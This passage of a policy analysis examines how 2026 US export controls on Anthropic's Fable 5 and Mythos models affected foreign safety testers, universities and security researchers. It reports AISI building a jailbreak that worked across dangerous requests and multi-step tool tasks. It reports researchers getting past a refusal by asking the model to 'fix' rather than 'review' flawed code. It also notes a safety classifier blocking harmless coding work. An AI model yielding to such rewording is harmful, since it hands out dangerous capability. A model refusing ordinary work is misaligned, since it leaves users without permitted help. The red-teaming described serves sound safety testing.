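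A Chinese doctoral student in Boston can study an open-weight model under either control, because the EAR does not cover published weights. Both controls would therefore push university research towards open models. Open models are adequate for studying many questions about how models learn, but testing whether Fable 5's safeguards work requires access to Fable 5 itself.

Universities that use closed models would also have to do more checks on their users. For example, a professor would have to ask students for immigration papers before having them try to jailbreak a controlled model. After the June order, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls on users' nationality.

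The R Street Institute, a think tank, points out that the June order did not stop an American from querying the model and forwarding the answers to a foreigner. An evaluator in London could therefore work around the order by sending a fixed set of questions to a colleague in Virginia, who would email back the answers. This would work for a benchmark but would work badly for jailbreaking, where each prompt depends on the last answer. The EAR also forbid acting with intent to evade a licence requirement, so a laboratory would want a lawyer's opinion before doing this routinely.

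### Foreign staff and how many there are

A control on model weights would require a licence for a foreign interpretability researcher, who works with the weights and activations every day. A foreign engineer at the same laboratory who trains a safety classifier needs thousands of the model's answers but may never touch its weights. That engineer's work would require a licence only if the control covered all use of the model.

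Rozenshtein warned in June that even a control limited to weights might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. R Street objects that a company can't geofence a foreign-born engineer in its San Francisco office. This is a fair point about customers but a weak one about staff, because an employer knows its engineers' immigration status and can quickly close their accounts, though it would have difficulty finding someone else to do the work.

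No laboratory publishes how many of its employees are foreign persons in the legal sense. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate by CSET, the Georgetown research centre, that about 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. That group is much larger than the one the deemed-export rule covers, because it includes naturalised citizens, green-card holders and Americans who took a degree abroad.

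The same article cites MacroPolo's talent tracker, in which 38 percent of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. This figure also measures education, not citizenship. Figures on doctorates are closer to the legal category, because students on temporary visas are foreign persons. These students have earned more than half of US computer science doctorates for years, and many stay to work. The share of foreign persons at the laboratories is therefore probably large, but nobody outside the laboratories can say whether it is closer to 20 percent or 50 percent.

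According to Just Security, The Information reported that officials had previously suggested barring foreign employees of US laboratories from frontier models, and that industry resistance kept the idea out of the June executive order.

Export rules already affect some safety staff, even without controls on models themselves. Dangerous-capability evaluations are designed to elicit answers that may be controlled technology, so a laboratory may need a licence to let a Chinese citizen test a model for chemical weapons capabilities. If the answers are technical data under the arms rules, the laboratory is less likely to get a licence, because the State Department has a policy of denying them for Chinese nationals. Just Security expects laboratories to keep those employees out of certain weapons evaluations while leaving them general access to the model.

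### What testers lost in June

On 9 June, the day Fable 5 was released, Davies posted an account of AISI's work on the model. Within a few hours of getting access, Davies and a colleague had a jailbreak that produced malicious answers to single questions. In two more days, they extended it to some tasks in which the model takes several steps with software tools. The post, quoted in The Stack's *Anthropic forced to switch off new models by abrupt export control*, described "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak", meaning one that works on many kinds of dangerous request.

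Three days later the order made further work of this kind impossible. Commerce had issued it in response to one jailbreak, and it cut off a team that was good at finding them. Theo Bearman, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, pointed out that while the ban lasted, AISI could not "help Anthropic better address the vulnerabilities" that worried the US government.

Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British researchers were studying and British hospitals were piloting (Bracy, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost the offer days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*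 (2026).

Security researchers in the United States also lost access to the models, because Anthropic had switched them off for everyone. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised the open letter against the order, and the letter had nearly 150 signatures by 16 June. "They've set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research," Stamos said in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

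Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce advisory committee, read the Amazon paper behind the order after Anthropic shared it with her privately. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers gave the models open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when asked to "fix this code". The researchers then turned its output, partly by hand, into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work and predicts that any attempt to block it would make the model worse at defence.

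That prediction was at least partly right, because the new classifier interrupts harmless coding work, and Anthropic sends the flagged requests to the older Opus 4.8. Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* argues that most of the organisations that need help will never qualify for Mythos. So the order still hinders defenders after its withdrawal, though neither Anthropic nor Moussouris says how many requests the classifier wrongly stops.

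A licence would not have come in time to help anyone, because BIS took 62 days on average to process an application in 2025 and the order lasted 18 days. Pre-release testing moves much faster than licensing. AISI published its findings on the first Mythos model in April, six days after Anthropic announced the model. The four members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick asked what criteria and timeline would apply to licences, according to the letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office.

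The letter of 26 June exempted Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that the letter explicitly mentions deemed exports. Commerce still believed it could require a licence for a foreign engineer's use of the model, but had decided not to. According to Chatham House, every organisation on the letter's list was American, so Anthropic's international partners had to wait longer.

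### The hold on British testing

AISI lost access again in September, although this time no licence was required. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and, for the first time, did not give AISI the model for pre-release testing. OpenAI was still cooperating. The British government said AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release the week before.

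On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until US officials had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners got the models (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

The administration reversed this in October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report that US developers could again give Britain early access without getting into trouble with the administration. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, was very confident that AISI would test the latest models, but he told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (quoted in Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before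 release*, 2026).

Narayan had reason to be careful, because the administration had not published its framework for reviewing models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists unknowns about the framework, including whether it rules out sharing models with foreign governments.

### The case for controls

The best argument for a control on weights is that anyone with a single copy can duplicate the model and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. By contrast, a provider can withdraw hosted access quickly, as Anthropic showed when it turned off two models within hours.

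Insiders are a real danger. Linwei Ding had permission to use many of the Google files he copied. Beijing can also pressure a Chinese citizen whose parents live in China, and Chinese law obliges citizens to support intelligence work. Shortly before the June order, Senator Jim Banks urged the administration to consider how to protect weights from theft by China and other adversaries, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026). Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that Washington should treat the laboratories' security as its own responsibility rather than leave it to private business decisions.

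The White House had some reason to want to go first, because outside testers also add risk. If a laboratory sends weights to London, it has to protect them at a second site. Testers may also get a more dangerous version of a model than customers do, since AISI, as a trusted testing partner, can switch off developers' cyber filters. Someone who tests a model that finds software flaws may learn about flaws in American systems before the owners of those systems do.

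Citizenship only roughly indicates which insiders are dangerous, though. A Chinese citizen whose parents are vulnerable to pressure stops being a foreign person under the rules after getting a green card, even though the parents are still just as vulnerable. The rules also never cover an American with debts. Security measures that apply regardless of nationality can be more effective. For example, if a laboratory limits outgoing data to 10 megabytes a second, copying a terabyte takes about 28 hours, which gives security staff a decent chance of noticing.

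Excluding foreign testers also makes models less secure. According to The Star, AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and its red team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. AISI reports the gaps it finds to the companies, which try to fix them. The institute would be hard to replace. The British government has backed it with £360 million, while its American counterpart, CAISI, was due to receive about $10 million in 2026.

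The case for export controls is strong for raw weights and the few people who can transfer them, but much weaker for testing on the developer's own servers, where the developer can log every prompt and end the session. For a model with unusual cyber abilities, a short delay while US agencies examine it first may be worthwhile, but an open-ended ban on foreign testing leaves more faults for attackers to find.

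### Tools a laboratory can use

Just Security proposes that a laboratory's technology control plan match the vetting of staff to their access. The laboratory would check most employees' immigration status and screen them against restricted-party lists. Those who query unreleased models or run weapons and cyber evaluations would also answer questions about their contacts abroad. The few who can move raw weights or disable safeguards would undergo vetting closer to that for a US security clearance.

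This approach can clear a Chinese engineer who has no worrying ties and flag an American who has debts. It is legally complicated in California, where most of the laboratories are based, because an employer there that hires an outside firm to investigate someone must disclose the inquiry and let the person request the report. An expert on economic espionage told a Senate committee that a counterintelligence assessment should not be shared with a job candidate. A national security memorandum in June directed federal agencies to help willing AI companies, and that help may include vetting. The government could then keep the sensitive parts of an assessment to itself, but an engineer might lose access because of evidence they are not allowed to see.

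An exemption for regular employees removes the licence requirement for staff, which a control plan alone does not. BIS included one in its January 2025 rule on weights. Such an exemption is the simplest tool for a laboratory, but it does not help outside evaluators, visiting academics or summer students. BIS could make it conditional on a control plan with graded vetting, which would address much of the concern about insiders without requiring thousands of individual applications.

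Locked research environments suit people whom that exemption doesn't cover. An environment that returns only approved results can avoid a release under a control on weights, but it doesn't help under a control on all use. Testers also have reason to dislike these environments, because the developer may be able to see their methods. A government institute, for example, won't want to ask secret questions about biological weapons where a company can read them.

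Some licence exceptions let companies share certain controlled technology with nationals of partner countries. Just Security notes that no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals, who would need individual licences. A separate exception for cooperating governments might let AISI receive some controlled items for official use. But section 744.22, which Commerce cited in June, allows almost no exceptions, so AISI could not have relied on that one.

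### What happened after BIS listed Huawei

People can withdraw from international work when they aren't sure what an export rule covers, as some American engineers did after BIS put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. The listing meant that US companies needed a licence to give Huawei technology subject to the EAR. Huawei's engineers sat on the international committees that write standards for mobile networks, where engineers from rival companies explain technical proposals to each other. American companies did not know whether speaking at these meetings now counted as an export. Some of their engineers stopped taking part, and industry groups complained that this gave Huawei a stronger voice.

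The IEEE, the engineering society that had worried about cryptography papers in 1977, went further in late May 2019 and stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals. Chinese scientists protested, and the society lifted the restriction within days, after Commerce clarified the rules. The EAR already excluded drafts that authors send to reviewers in the hope of publication, so the IEEE had probably restricted more than the law required.

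BIS issued guidance that August, but the doubts continued. In June 2020, thirteen months after the listing, BIS published a rule that let companies release some technology to Huawei without a licence when they were contributing to a standard in a recognised body. The technology had to be EAR99 or controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons. Because the rule covered only Huawei and its affiliates, companies had the same doubts about other listed firms until BIS extended it to the whole Entity List in September 2022.

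Security researchers had a similar experience with the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among about 40 countries on which exports to control. In 2013 its members added "intrusion software", in language so broad that it covered people reporting a flaw to the company that could fix it. The text would also have required licences for the urgent sharing needed to respond to a cyberattack. Moussouris was one of the American experts who renegotiated it, and the members added exemptions for defenders in 2017.

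### An exception for safety testing

BIS could write a similar exception for people who test AI models. The Wassenaar text is the better template because it exempts an activity, that of finding a flaw or analysing it with those responsible for fixing it. A version for AI could cover access to a hosted model, with filters off if necessary, for testers who report their findings to the developer or to a government body such as CAISI. It could exclude copies of the weights, which are the hardest thing to get back.

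Safety testing compares favourably with the Huawei case in that most testers abroad work in allied countries, whereas the 2020 rule helped Americans talk to a company the US government had blacklisted. But that rule covered low-level technology intended for public documents. A safety test may involve an unreleased model, and testers often keep the worst findings private.

An exception would also need to define who counts as a tester, since someone developing a jailbreak for an attack does much the same work as AISI. The practical answer is a list of approved organisations, like the one attached to the letter of 26 June. But Lutnick reserved the right to change that list "at any time", as Axios reported, and an evaluator that embarrassed the government or a favoured company might be removed. RUSI asks who sets such tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse those excluded have. BIS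 should have to answer those questions in the regulation.

Timing matters even more, because an exception for safety testing is useful only if it exists before the next order. The standards exception took thirteen months and the Wassenaar exemptions took about four years, while AISI may have a few days to test a model before release. The exception should also state that an is-informed letter does not override it unless the letter mentions testing. Otherwise, BIS could cancel it at short notice. Writing such an exception into a letter is not difficult. The letter of 26 June restored access for Anthropic's foreign staff in a single sentence, and Commerce could have included the same sentence, naming AISI, in the first letter.

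With those terms, an exception would probably have kept AISI working through June. It would not have helped in September, when the White House only made a request and Anthropic appears to have agreed. Companies have reason to take such requests seriously. Emil Michael, a senior Defense Department official, has since vowed to use export controls, among other tools, against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*.
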